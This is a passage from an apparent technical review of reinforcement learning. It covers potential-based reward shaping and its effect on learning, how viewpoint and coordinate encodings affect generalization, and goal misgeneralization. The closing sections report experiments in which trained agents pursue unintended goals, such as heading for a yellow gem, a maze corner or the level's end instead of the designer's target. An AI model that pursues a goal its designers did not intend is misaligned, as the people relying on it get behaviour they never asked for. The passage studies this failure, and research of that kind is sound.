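Suppose B has potential 1 and every other state has potential 0. The move from A to B earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the move from B to the goal earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Going on still returns 0.9 and quitting still returns 0.5, but the reward for going on arrives one move earlier.

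An agent that considers only its next reward would quit in the original task, where it compares 0.5 with 0, and continue in the shaped task, where it compares 0.5 with 0.9. The same is true of any agent whose discount factor is below 0.5, because it values the delayed reward of 1 at less than 0.5. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the agent and the shaping formula use the same discount factor.

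Two similar-looking changes do alter the optimal policy. The first gives potential 1 to the state that the agent enters by quitting, so quitting earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Because the episode ends there, the agent never makes the later move that would subtract the 0.9. The second adds −0.5 to every reward, so quitting returns 0 and going on returns −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.05.

| Version of the task | Return from quitting | Rewards for going on | Return from going on | Better choice |
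|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0, then 1 | 0.9 | Go on |
| Potential 1 at B | 0.5 | 0.9, then 0 | 0.9 | Go on |
| Potential 1 at the quit state | 1.4 | 0, then 1 | 0.9 | Quit |
| −0.5 on every step | 0 | −0.5, then 0.5 | −0.05 | Quit |

The constant penalty would be harmless if episodes never ended, because every policy would incur it forever. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant *c* to every reward is the same as giving every state the potential *c*/(γ − 1). For *c* = −0.5 and γ = 0.9, that potential is 5. When episodes end, final states must have potential 0, so the penalty on the last move must be 5 instead of 0.5. Quitting then returns −4.5 and going on returns −4.1, which restores the original gap of 0.4.

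### Shaping as a choice of starting values

After a move that earns reward *r*, Q-learning adjusts its estimate of the action's return in proportion to the error

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. The first receives shaping rewards, while the second receives only the original rewards but starts with its estimates in each state raised by that state's potential. On a first move from *s* to *s′*, both learners' errors include γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), which comes from the shaping reward in the first learner and from the raised estimates in the second. Both learners therefore make the same adjustment, so the difference between their estimates stays the same and the same argument applies to the next move.

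After the same experience, the two learners also choose their next action with the same probabilities, provided that the choice depends only on differences between the estimates in a state. Most common rules meet this condition, including ε-greedy, which picks the action with the highest estimate except for a small share of random moves. Final states need potential 0 because Q-learning fixes the value of a finished episode at zero, so there is no starting estimate to raise.

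Shaping a lookup-table learner therefore amounts to choosing its initial estimates, which control how it explores. Suppose a Q-learner in the quitting task starts with every estimate at zero, always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. If it quits in the first episode, the estimate for quitting rises above zero and it quits in every later episode. If it goes on, it learns that B is valuable, but its estimate for going on from A stays at zero until it goes on again in the second episode. Both choices are random ties, so it settles on going on in only a quarter of runs.

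With potential 1 at B, the agent needs to choose to go on only once, so the share rises to half. With potential 1 at both A and B, quitting earns −0.5 and going on earns −0.1 for the first move. Whichever action the agent tries first gives a negative reward, so it tries the other, and it settles on going on in every run. All three versions have the same optimal policy.

Wiewiora reports that if estimates start below the true values, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, but that in deterministic tasks, starting above the true values reduces this to polynomial time. Work cited in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) likewise found that how fast ε-greedy agents learn depends on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potentials.

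### Shifting every potential by a constant

The last version of the quitting task differs from the original only in that the potential of every non-final state is 1 instead of 0. Müller and Kudenko work out how large such a shift should be. Suppose all of a Q-learner's estimates start at *Q*₀. After its first try at an action, the estimate rises if the shaped reward is more than (1 − γ)*Q*₀ and falls if it is less. Moves towards the goal should therefore earn more than this threshold, and other moves less. If an ordinary move earns *r* before shaping, the designer can achieve this more reliably by adding *b*/(γ − 1) to each non-final potential, where

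*b* = (1 − γ)*Q*₀ − *r*.

They tested this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, a discount factor of 0.95 and a potential that rose towards the goal. The estimates started at −1, 0 or 1. When only the goal gave a reward, agents reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if *b* matched the starting estimate. The matching values were −0.05, 0 and 0.05 per step, so a change of just 0.05 determined whether the agent learned the task in time.

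When the reward was instead −1 per step, and the matching shift was applied, some agents learned quickly over five runs and others did not learn at all. A shift of about 1 per step lowers the potentials by about 20, so an agent gains about 20 on reaching any final state. Training cut off each episode after 250 steps and treated the agent's position at that point as final. Some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

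The shift *b* also affected DQN. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step, shaping sped up learning when *b* was zero or negative, but agents with a positive *b* scored close to zero. In Mountain Car, where the agent must build up a car's speed to climb a hill and loses 1 per step, agents solved the task reliably only with *b* = 0 or *b* = 1, and *b* = 1 gave the best policies.

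Discounting also creates a problem for potentials that change gradually. With γ = 0.9, moving from a state with potential 1 to one with potential 1.1 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1.1 − 1 = −0.01, so the agent is slightly penalized for making progress.

Müller and Kudenko tested all their agents on their training tasks. The agents that did poorly had not learned the task in the time available, so these experiments don't show how equally successful agents would differ in a new situation.

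### When policy gradients are unaffected

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust an action's probability according to its advantage, which is the action's expected return minus the policy's average return from the same state. Shaping subtracts Φ(*s*) from both, so the advantage does not change. An agent that knew its exact advantages would make the same updates with or without shaping and finish with the same policy, including in states it had never visited. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) states this result and adds that practical algorithms depart from it.

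In practice, agents estimate advantages from samples. If an agent uses the full return to the end of each episode, shaping shifts every sample from a state by the same −Φ(*s*). This leaves the average update unchanged but may change its variance. If GRPO treats each whole response as one episode and doesn't discount, shaping changes the return of every response to a prompt by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change.

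PPO usually also relies on a critic, a second network that predicts returns. If the critic's predictions already included the −Φ(*s*) shift, the estimated advantages would match those in the unshaped task. At the start of training they do not. A common formula blends observed rewards with the critic's predictions according to a setting λ, where λ = 1 uses the full observed return and λ = 0 uses only the next reward plus a prediction. If the critic's predictions are the same with and without shaping, then shaping changes the estimated advantage in state *s*₀ by

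−Φ(*s*₀) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(*s*₁) + γλΦ(*s*₂) + (γλ)²Φ(*s*₃) + …].

The first term is the same for every action. The rest depends on where the action leads, so it pushes the agent towards states with high potential until the critic has learned the shift.

At λ = 1 the push disappears. In the quitting task at λ = 0, an agent whose critic predicts zero everywhere compares 0.5 with 0 in the original version and 0.5 with 0.9 in the shaped one. An agent with an untrained critic is therefore as short-sighted as one that looks only at its next reward. If it stops exploring before the critic improves, it can end up with different policies in the two versions.

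### A running robot

In 2023, Jeon and colleagues tested shaping on a simulated humanoid robot that learned to run with PPO. All three versions of the task included basic rewards, mainly for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, and the first version had no others. The second also rewarded the robot directly at every step for an upright body, a body height near 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. The third used the same three quantities as potentials. The team trained ten policies on each version.

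All three groups reached similar scores on the basic rewards. Potential-based shaping gave slightly faster learning and a slightly higher final score, but its clearest benefit was lower variance between runs: 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the basic rewards alone. When the team varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its normal value, performance also changed much less with potential-based shaping than with direct shaping.

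The robots also moved differently. Those trained with direct shaping held their bodies at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the rewarded height, while those trained with potential-based shaping averaged 0.639 metres. Robots trained on the basic rewards alone often ran with their legs turned inward, which both kinds of shaping corrected. In a test at the limits of the commanded speeds, the robots trained without shaping often failed during turns. Such differences in behaviour can occur even when the optimal policy is unchanged.

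However, the shaping did not strictly preserve the optimal policy. Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable when the shaping formula included the discount factor, so they used Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) while PPO kept its discount factor of 0.99. That expression equals the correct shaping reward plus 0.01 × Φ(*s′*), so the robot still received a direct reward for the shaped quantities. It is unclear how this extra term affected the robot's gait.

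### Rewards that depend on the action

If a designer makes the potential depend on actions as well as states, the value of each action falls by that action's potential, Φ(*s*, *a*), which can change the ranking. In the quitting task, a potential of 1 for going on in A, and 0 for everything else, lowers the value of going on in A from 0.9 to −0.1. The agent has to add the potential back before it compares actions.

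Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found that a published method had got this correction wrong. The method turned a person's advice into a potential that it updated during training, and its inventors believed that starting the potential at zero made any correction unnecessary. Behboudian and colleagues proved that bad advice could still lead to a worse final policy. With the right correction, good advice no longer sped up learning. They proposed a simpler method, PIES, which gradually reduces the advice's influence to zero during training.

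*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker requirement, that every action that was optimal before shaping stays tied for best and every other action stays worse. In the quitting task, a designer could add 0.3 to the reward for quitting, because 0.8 is still less than 0.9. A potential that is zero in final states cannot make this change, because it leaves the gap between the two actions at 0.4.

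One has to know the task's values to check the requirement. ADOPS, a method from Forbes and colleagues, uses separate critics to predict the original return and the return from bonuses. It lowers a bonus just enough to keep an apparently inferior action from looking best, and raises a bonus that would make a good action look worse than the alternatives. The proof assumes that the values are accurate and that the algorithm does not settle on a policy that a small change would improve. If a critic is inaccurate, ADOPS can therefore adjust the wrong bonuses.

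ADOPS was tested on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, using a bonus for unfamiliar screens. None of the earlier methods for preserving the optimal policy did better than the unmodified bonus. One subtracted all the bonuses at the end of the episode and never earned any points. To offset discounting, it has to multiply each bonus it subtracts by 1/γ for every step since the bonus was given. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a bonus from the start of a 1,000-step episode becomes a penalty about 23,000 times as large at the end. PIES did well at first but declined as its bonus faded. All versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the unmodified bonus, and the difference was statistically significant for the best version, which phased in the adjustments gradually (*p* = 0.038).

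### Learned potentials

The ideal potential of a state is the best return available from it. In the quitting task this is 0.9 at A and 1 at B. Quitting then earns 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and both moves on the way to the goal earn 0. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, prove that in general this potential gives optimal actions an expected immediate reward of zero and all other actions a negative one. An agent therefore no longer needs to look ahead.

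A designer who knew these values would hardly need to train an agent, so practical methods estimate them. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own current value estimates as the potential. The optimal policy stays the same even if the potential changes during training, as long as each shaping reward subtracts the potential that the current state had when the agent arrived in it. But when the potential changes, shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing starting values.

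In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn the potential from a model that can interpret images. The model receives a short description of the goal and two pictures of a robot arm, and picks the one that shows more progress. A second network learns a score from many such choices, and this score becomes the potential. They compared this method with the original rewards, which are given only when the object is in its goal position, and with a method that adds the learned score directly to those rewards.

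The image model's choices were correct 48% to 75% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same side. Shaping still improved on the original rewards in all seven tasks, though only slightly in the two where the choices were no better than chance. Adding the score directly to the reward interfered with learning in three tasks: pressing a button, turning on a stove burner and flipping a light switch. Müller and Kudenko also used choices that were always wrong to train agents to open a door. These agents learned slowly at first but still learned the task, as one would expect from the theorem if agents explore enough.

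### Rewards that agree in one place and not in another

Skalse and colleagues sort changes to a reward function by what each change preserves. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. Other changes preserve them only for particular transition probabilities, so two reward functions can have the same optimal policies in training and different ones elsewhere.

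One such change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.6 or bet on a coin. One reward function gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and another does the reverse. With a fair coin, the bet has an expected reward of 0.5 under either function, so the agent should take the 0.6. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the agent should bet under the first function but not the second. Optimal behaviour with the fair coin therefore can't show which reward function the agent has. Rewards for transitions that cannot happen in training can take any value without changing the optimal policy in training.

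This ambiguity matters in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that an inferred reward that includes shaping may stop producing optimal behaviour when the environment's dynamics change. This is compatible with the theorem because the problem lies in how the learned function stores the shaping. According to *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022), a shaping term can have the training environment's next state built into it, which may not match the next state in a new environment.

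In the quitting task, for example, going on from A earns 0.9 when B has potential 1. A learned reward function might assign this 0.9 to the action of going on from A, without reference to B. If the same action in a new environment leads into a ditch, where the episode ends with no reward, the learned function still gives 0.9, and an agent trained on it goes into the ditch instead of quitting for 0.5. If the designer recalculates the shaping from the state the agent reaches, going into the ditch earns 0 and the agent quits.

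A learned reward can also be wrong in a new environment without doing damage. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network to predict rewards in a grid world. The true reward was 1 for reaching a goal block, which appeared in the top-left or bottom-right corner, and 0 otherwise. The agent covers the block on reaching it, so the network learned to output 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 when one was.

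The team then placed goal blocks in both corners. One block now remained visible when the agent reached the other, so the network gave outputs of about 0 at a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere. PPO agents trained on these outputs still earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal was still the best option under the learned reward. Michaud and colleagues note that this would change if the environment contained an object that removed all the goal blocks. The learned reward would favour touching that object, after which the true reward would be 0.

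### What shaping could change in unfamiliar states

In these transfer examples, agents train again in the new environment. The theorem on potential-based shaping compares optimal policies, so it does not determine how a particular agent that has stopped learning will act in a state it never visited during training.

Wiewiora showed that, for a lookup table, shaping is equivalent to raising all the starting estimates in a state by the same amount. It therefore creates no preference between actions in a state the agent has never visited. The same reasoning extends to a learner that scores each action with its own weighted sum of the state's features, if the potential is also a weighted sum of those features. Shaping is then equivalent to adding the potential's weights to the starting weights of every action. Training corrects these weights more fully for actions the agent takes often, and the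 remaining uncorrected part can favour one action over another in a new state.

A deep network generally has no such exact counterpart, but shaping changes what it has to learn. Without shaping, a DQN agent must estimate the return remaining from each state. With the ideal potential, the best action in every state is worth zero, so the network only needs to learn how much worse the other actions are. Because all states then have equal value, an experiment could check whether DQN still represents mirrored maze states similarly.

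The shaping experiments mostly measure learning speed and performance on the training task. In *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020) based a potential on the body positions of a runner in a video. After 12 hours of training, their simulated runner was twice as fast as one trained without shaping. When they based the potential on a weak simulated runner instead, the shaped agent performed more than twice as well as that runner after 20 hours. This shows that a poor potential need not limit the final policy, but both comparisons used the training course. Zou and colleagues apply a potential learned on earlier tasks to new ones, but they aim to help agents learn the new tasks faster. The humanoid's turning test comes closer to testing generalization, although its commands were at the edge of the training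 range and its shaping was not exact.

A stricter experiment could give shaped and unshaped agents the earlier test on the 2×2 grid, in which the green goal cell stays in the top-right corner during training and moves only afterwards. The designer could base the potential on distance to either the green cell or the top-right corner. These distances are always equal during training, so either potential would produce the same reward for every move. Shaping might still affect whether the agent learns to follow the colour or the position, but the agent could not infer from the shaping rewards which one the designer intended.

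## How the agent's viewpoint affects what it can do in new situations

An agent can see the same room either as a fixed overhead picture in which the agent moves, or as an agent-centred (egocentric) picture in which the agent stays in the middle and the room moves around it.

In a nine-by-nine grid that contains the agent and one object, the overhead picture has 81 × 80 = 6,480 possible arrangements, but the object can have only 288 positions relative to the agent. An object one square to the agent's right can appear in 72 places on the overhead picture. In an agent-centred picture it always appears in the same place, so the agent can learn just once that it should step right.

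Convolutional networks avoid only part of this repetition. Their filters can recognize an object anywhere in the picture, but the next layer usually has separate weights for each part of it. What the network learns about an object in one corner may therefore not apply when the object is in another.

### Putting objects on a bed

*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tested how viewpoint affects an agent's ability to follow new instructions. The agents practised lifting ten objects but putting only three of them on a bed. They were then tested on putting the other seven there.

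The agent saw the whole nine-by-nine grid in the overhead version, but only the five-by-five area around itself in the agent-centred version. In a third version, it saw a simulated 3D room in first person. The team trained five agents on each version.

| Version | Training accuracy | Test accuracy (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead grid | 0.99 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| Agent-centred grid | 0.93 | 0.60 ± 0.14 |
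| 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |

Besides having a different viewpoint, the 3D room has 26 actions instead of the grid's four, and finding an object there takes about 20 moves instead of six. The two grids share the same actions and rules, but the smaller window hides part of the room. This could have helped by forcing the agent to remember what it had seen.

Hill and colleagues tested whether the agent-centred view helped because it hid part of the room. They enlarged the window until the whole room was always visible, at a slightly lower resolution. Test accuracy was 0.64, so the benefit did not depend on hiding anything. They also tested whether the overhead view did worse because a carried object covers the agent and makes its position harder to see. Making the agent visible behind the object did not help, and test accuracy was 0.38.

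When the whole room is visible, changing the viewpoint is close to an exact re-encoding, because the position of the walls shows where the agent is. This makes the experiment one of the better approximations to the strict test. However, it measured whether agents carried out an instruction, not which goal they pursued. When agents with the overhead view failed, they either put the wrong object on the bed or ran out of time without acting decisively, which looks more like confusion than competent pursuit of another goal.

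A moving viewpoint also gives the agent more varied pictures of each object. In a separate task with new combinations of colour and shape, an agent that could move around chose the right object every time. A classifier with almost the same network, trained on single still images, was right 80% of the time. The agent and the classifier differed in training method as well as in the images they saw, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of viewpoint.

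### Relative coordinates

A designer can also centre a list of coordinates on the agent by replacing each object's position *p* with *p* − *q*, where *q* is the agent's position. Shifting the whole scene by *b* doesn't change these relative positions, because (*p* + *b*) − (*q* + *b*) = *p* − *q*.

*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) compares absolute and relative coordinates in 13 Atari games, with five training runs for each type of agent. The agents given coordinates used PPO with either a simple fully connected network or a transformer, which treated the objects as an unordered set. The baseline was a convolutional network that saw pixels. The table gives scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. It also shows how much of their score the agents lost, without further training, when the researchers shifted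 the screen or altered the game. Each of these tests covered ten of the games.

| Network and input | Score in original games | Loss on shifted screens | Loss in altered games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, absolute coordinates | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Fully connected, relative coordinates | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Transformer, absolute coordinates | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative coordinates | 1.10 | about 1% | 4% |
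| Convolutional, pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |

A few games account for much of the transformer's improvement. In Asterix, its average score rose from about 10,800 to 213,500. Its Pong score fell from 18 to 13, perhaps because relative coordinates leave out the player's own position.

The result for shifted screens is expected because shifting the screen doesn't change relative coordinates. An agent that uses them receives exactly the same input as before, so the situation isn't new to it. The altered games are a stronger test of generalization. In Pong, fully connected agents averaged 18 points with either type of coordinates. When the experimenters hid the opponent's paddle, agents with relative coordinates still averaged 18, but those with absolute coordinates fell to −19. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, agents with relative coordinates scored 32 and those with absolute coordinates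 scored 31. With the cars stopped, which should make crossing easier, the first group still scored 32 but the second scored 0.

These agents used the same algorithm, type of network and rewards, and their training scores were nearly equal, yet they behaved very differently after training. The Pong comparison still doesn't meet the strict test because relative coordinates can discard the player's position. Hiding the paddle may also have disrupted the two kinds of input differently, so the absolute-coordinate agents' lower score doesn't prove that they relied on the paddle.

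The same team's game Tag comes closer to an exact re-encoding. The player chases a moving target among five distractors and two fixed landmarks. One version uses absolute coordinates, and the other uses relative coordinates, which are centred on the player and turn with it. Both contain the same information, because an agent given relative coordinates could work out its absolute position and direction from the landmarks. In 500 steps, transformers made 22.4 catches with relative coordinates and 1.8 with absolute ones.

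Centring the coordinates on a landmark instead of the player also makes the input immune to shifts, but it gave only 1.4 catches. The benefit must therefore come from centring on something that matters to the agent's next action. Removing the landmarks after training hardly affected the player-centred agents, so they did not need to know their absolute position. But the agents with absolute coordinates never mastered the training task, so Tag shows a difference in how well the agents learn, not in how well they generalize after learning the task equally well.

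### When a new viewpoint removes information

*Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Ye, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) separates three changes that designers often combine. Translation puts the agent in the centre of the picture, rotation keeps it facing up, and cropping removes everything beyond a small window. With rotation, the designer also has to convert the agent's moves back, because "up" in the rotated picture may mean "right" in the game. Agents trained on five levels of simple arcade games did better on new levels with these changes combined. A drawback of cropping is that the agent can't see a distant key or door.

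Other studies of viewpoint remove information from the agent's input. Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022), in *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance*, recorded 50 runs in which people collected coins in a virtual field 160 metres wide. They trained agents to imitate each run, then improved the agents with PPO. The full input contained the agent's position and two egocentric variables: whether a coin was within 8 metres, and the direction of the nearest visible coin.

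The team then repeated the training with agents that saw only their position. Agents with the full input did better in 37 of 50 comparisons (74%) after imitation and in all 50 after reinforcement learning. However, coins disappear once collected, so the same position can occur with a coin nearby or with none left. An agent that sees only its position can't tell these situations apart, so it can't follow the policy "go to the nearest visible coin". Removing the egocentric variables therefore lowers the best return the agent can achieve, unlike an exact re-encoding of the input.

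Agents with only the egocentric variables also did worse than those with the full input. They had no memory, so when no coin was in view, they couldn't tell which part of the field they were in. The study shows that both kinds of information are useful for foraging, but it doesn't show how two presentations of the same information would compare.

### Observational overfitting

An agent-centred view can also introduce misleading cues. In a side-scrolling game such as Sonic, the camera follows the character, so clouds and other background objects move backwards as the character advances. Song and colleagues found that their Sonic agents paid attention to these objects and to the timer. They call the general problem observational overfitting, where an agent relies on observed features that correlate with progress in the training levels but don't affect how the game works.

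Their linear control problem, with its two projections of the state, shows why training doesn't remove this reliance. Let *s* be the state, *Ps* the best action, *Cs* the projection shared by all levels and *Ls* the level-specific one. Both matrices preserve lengths, so *C*ᵀ*C* and *L*ᵀ*L* are the identity. Within one level, the agent can divide its reliance between the two in any proportion α and still choose the best action:

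α*PC*ᵀ(*Cs*) + (1 − α)*PL*ᵀ(*Ls*) = α*Ps* + (1 − α)*Ps* = *Ps*.

In a new level with encoding *L′*, the second term becomes (1 − α)*PL*ᵀ*L′s*, which is generally the wrong action. Only an agent with α = 1 is unaffected. Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent can't remove the level-specific part in a one-step version of the problem.

In the fork task, a linear policy that starts with zero weights and trains on one level by gradient descent on squared error gives each of the two inputs half the influence, since they have equal scale. With *m* levels whose encodings hardly overlap, the stable input's share is *m*/(*m* + 1), or about 91% for ten levels, because every level strengthens it while each level-specific part of the encoding helps in only one. More varied training therefore reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

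Larger networks can also improve generalization. In the linear problem, adding layers or widening them narrowed the gap between training and test performance, even though this did not let the policy represent anything new. Song and colleagues also gave three convolutional networks only the level-specific input, so the networks had to memorize levels to succeed. The smallest memorized 30 levels but not 50, while the largest couldn't memorize even two. Song and colleagues suggest that the larger network's architecture biases it against memorizing.

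Ye and colleagues found a similar problem in a simplified version of Zelda. The key and the door were always to the agent's left in training and to its right in the test. Agents learned to go left and rarely won the test levels. Rotating the view should have hidden which direction was left, but the character rotated too, and the agents used its pixels to work out the direction. The team replaced the character with a plain square and randomized the direction it faced at the start. Going left when the key is on the right resembles goal misgeneralization, although an agent that had only memorized a sequence of moves would do the same.

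### Pixels, objects and rules

An agent that receives a list of objects can't rely on clouds or textures because it never sees them, but it can still rely on the wrong object. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball, so an agent can use the paddle to judge where the ball is.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered 15 Atari games, mostly in ways that should make them easier or no harder. More than 120 people learned the original games and then played the altered ones, and their average scores rose in 13 of the 15. Agents trained on pixels usually did much worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its score in ten games.

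Agents that observed objects rather than pixels were largely unaffected by changes of colour but still failed in most games with altered gameplay. The most robust of them used decision trees, which choose actions through a series of explicit tests, and their losses stayed below 30% in nine of the 15 games. But these agents differ from the pixel-based ones in both what they observe and how they represent a policy, so the comparison doesn't show that their observations alone made them robust.

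A designer can also remove distractions without replacing the picture with a list. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes a method that blacks out every pixel that doesn't belong to an object. The method reduced the agent's reliance on shortcuts in Pong, which suggests that some of the benefit of symbolic input comes from leaving out distractions.

Derstroff and colleagues' results make the encodings harder to rank. Their pixel-based agents' performance dropped most when the screen was shifted, but these agents handled the altered games about as well as agents with relative coordinates. They also kept their full score of 17 in Pong when the opponent's paddle disappeared, whereas Blüml and colleagues describe earlier pixel-based and symbolic agents that did worse. One group of agents may therefore learn a shortcut that another group trained on the same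 game does not. In Ms. Pac-Man, a new maze reduced the fully connected agents' scores by more than 90% with either kind of coordinates, and the pixel-based agents' score by almost as much.

### Policies that see only rewards

An agent that receives no observations of its surroundings can't be misled by their appearance. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained policies whose only inputs were their past rewards and actions. On a line where the reward rises as the agent approaches a target, such a policy can take a step, continue if the reward goes up, and turn back if it doesn't.

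Changing the colours in three tasks made no meaningful difference to these policies. A policy trained on a racing game seen from above also drove the same track in 3D without further training. Its inputs depend only on the game's rules and its own actions, so changing only the picture doesn't affect it. But potential-based shaping would change what this agent observes, because its observations are the rewards.

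The policies reached 95% of the score of policies that saw the full state when moving a point to a target, but only 66% when balancing a pole and 70% when racing. They need informative rewards throughout the task, because a single reward at the goal would give them no guidance on the way there. They also have to use some moves to find out where they are. On a plane, an agent needs at least two exploratory steps before it can locate the target. When the number of dimensions rose from two to six and the length of history stayed fixed, performance fell from 97% to 57% of the maximum.

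Training the reward-only policy also depends partly on observations. Byrd and colleagues added a penalty for deviating from the actions of an expert policy that received observations of the task, and this penalty was especially helpful in racing. A different encoding of those observations could produce a different expert and so indirectly change the reward-only policy.

The policy also still needs rewards after training. Where no reward is available, a second network can estimate it from images. In pole balancing, a reward-only policy scored 736 with estimated rewards, compared with 836 with true ones. A policy that needed an estimate of the full state scored 189, no better than random play. But because the reward estimates are based on images, a misleading change in appearance can again affect what the agent does.

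## How colour encoding affects which goal an agent pursues

The viewpoint experiments mostly measured reward. An experimenter can find out which goal an agent pursues by offering it two objects that each share one feature with the training goal and seeing which it goes to first.

### A yellow gem or a red line

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent from pixel observations to find a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The training rewards gave no reason to prefer either, because the goal had always been both yellow and a line. In 102 test runs, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, not counting cases where the red line blocked its way to the gem. This is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent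 to collect lines.

In one maze experiment, a piece of cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When the cheese was moved, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The best-known example of this behaviour is from CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When it was somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to do this.

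An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a policy that only moved right got it in 55.50%.

The CoinRun agent's critic and policy learned different goals from the same images and rewards. The critic predicted the highest return when the agent stood against the wall at the end of the level, but when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent walked straight through it in all 114 trials.

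### A smaller maze and many more agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why the maze agent preferred the gem. They first noticed that the original test slightly favoured the gem. The software shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent sees it, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. An agent with no preference that went to whichever object it could see, and chose at random if it could see both or neither, would pick the gem 65% of the time. That is well short of 89%, but visibility could explain part of the result.

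The researchers redrew the objects in pure colours and used only five-by-five mazes, in which both objects were always visible. The mazes had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

They then trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each. The agents differed only in their random seeds, which also determined the training mazes. Each agent took the same test of 1,000 new mazes, which gave two measurements:

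- Competence was the average number of steps the agent needed to reach an object. A trained agent took about four and an agent moving at random took 96.
- Preference was the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first.

An agent can step on one object by accident while heading for the other. To measure how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% counts as a full preference and 50% as none.

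Average length is an imperfect measure of competence because an agent that solves most mazes in four steps but gets stuck in the rest can average 200 steps. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this.

### Yellow in the red and green channels

The agent receives a colour image as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, so yellow has no grid of its own.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
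|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent has learned to find a yellow line using only the green channel. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem on a black background, it can see only the gem, so it goes there and seems to care about colour. If the red line is replaced with a green one, both objects are equally bright in the green channel and differ only in shape. The agent may now go to the line and seem to care about shape. An agent that relies on the red channel would do the opposite in each test.

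The first results, from mazes with textured backgrounds, only partly fit this explanation. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem and several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents preferred the line, others still preferred the gem, and most remained competent. When the line was blue, some agents lost competence.

If the agents that chose the gem over the green line relied on the red channel, they should have chosen the red line over the gem in the first test, but the red line produced no such split. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background textures were responsible. The textures contain more of some colours than others, which makes an object easier to see in some channels. On a textured background, the yellow line is also visible in the blue channel as a dark shape.

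### Black backgrounds

They trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds and tested them on 14 pairs of objects. The results for the red line against the yellow gem were now much closer to those for the green line against the yellow gem, as the channel explanation predicts. When the agents chose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. The agents that preferred red were somewhat less competent in this test, perhaps because of the colours of the walls or of the mouse that represents the agent.

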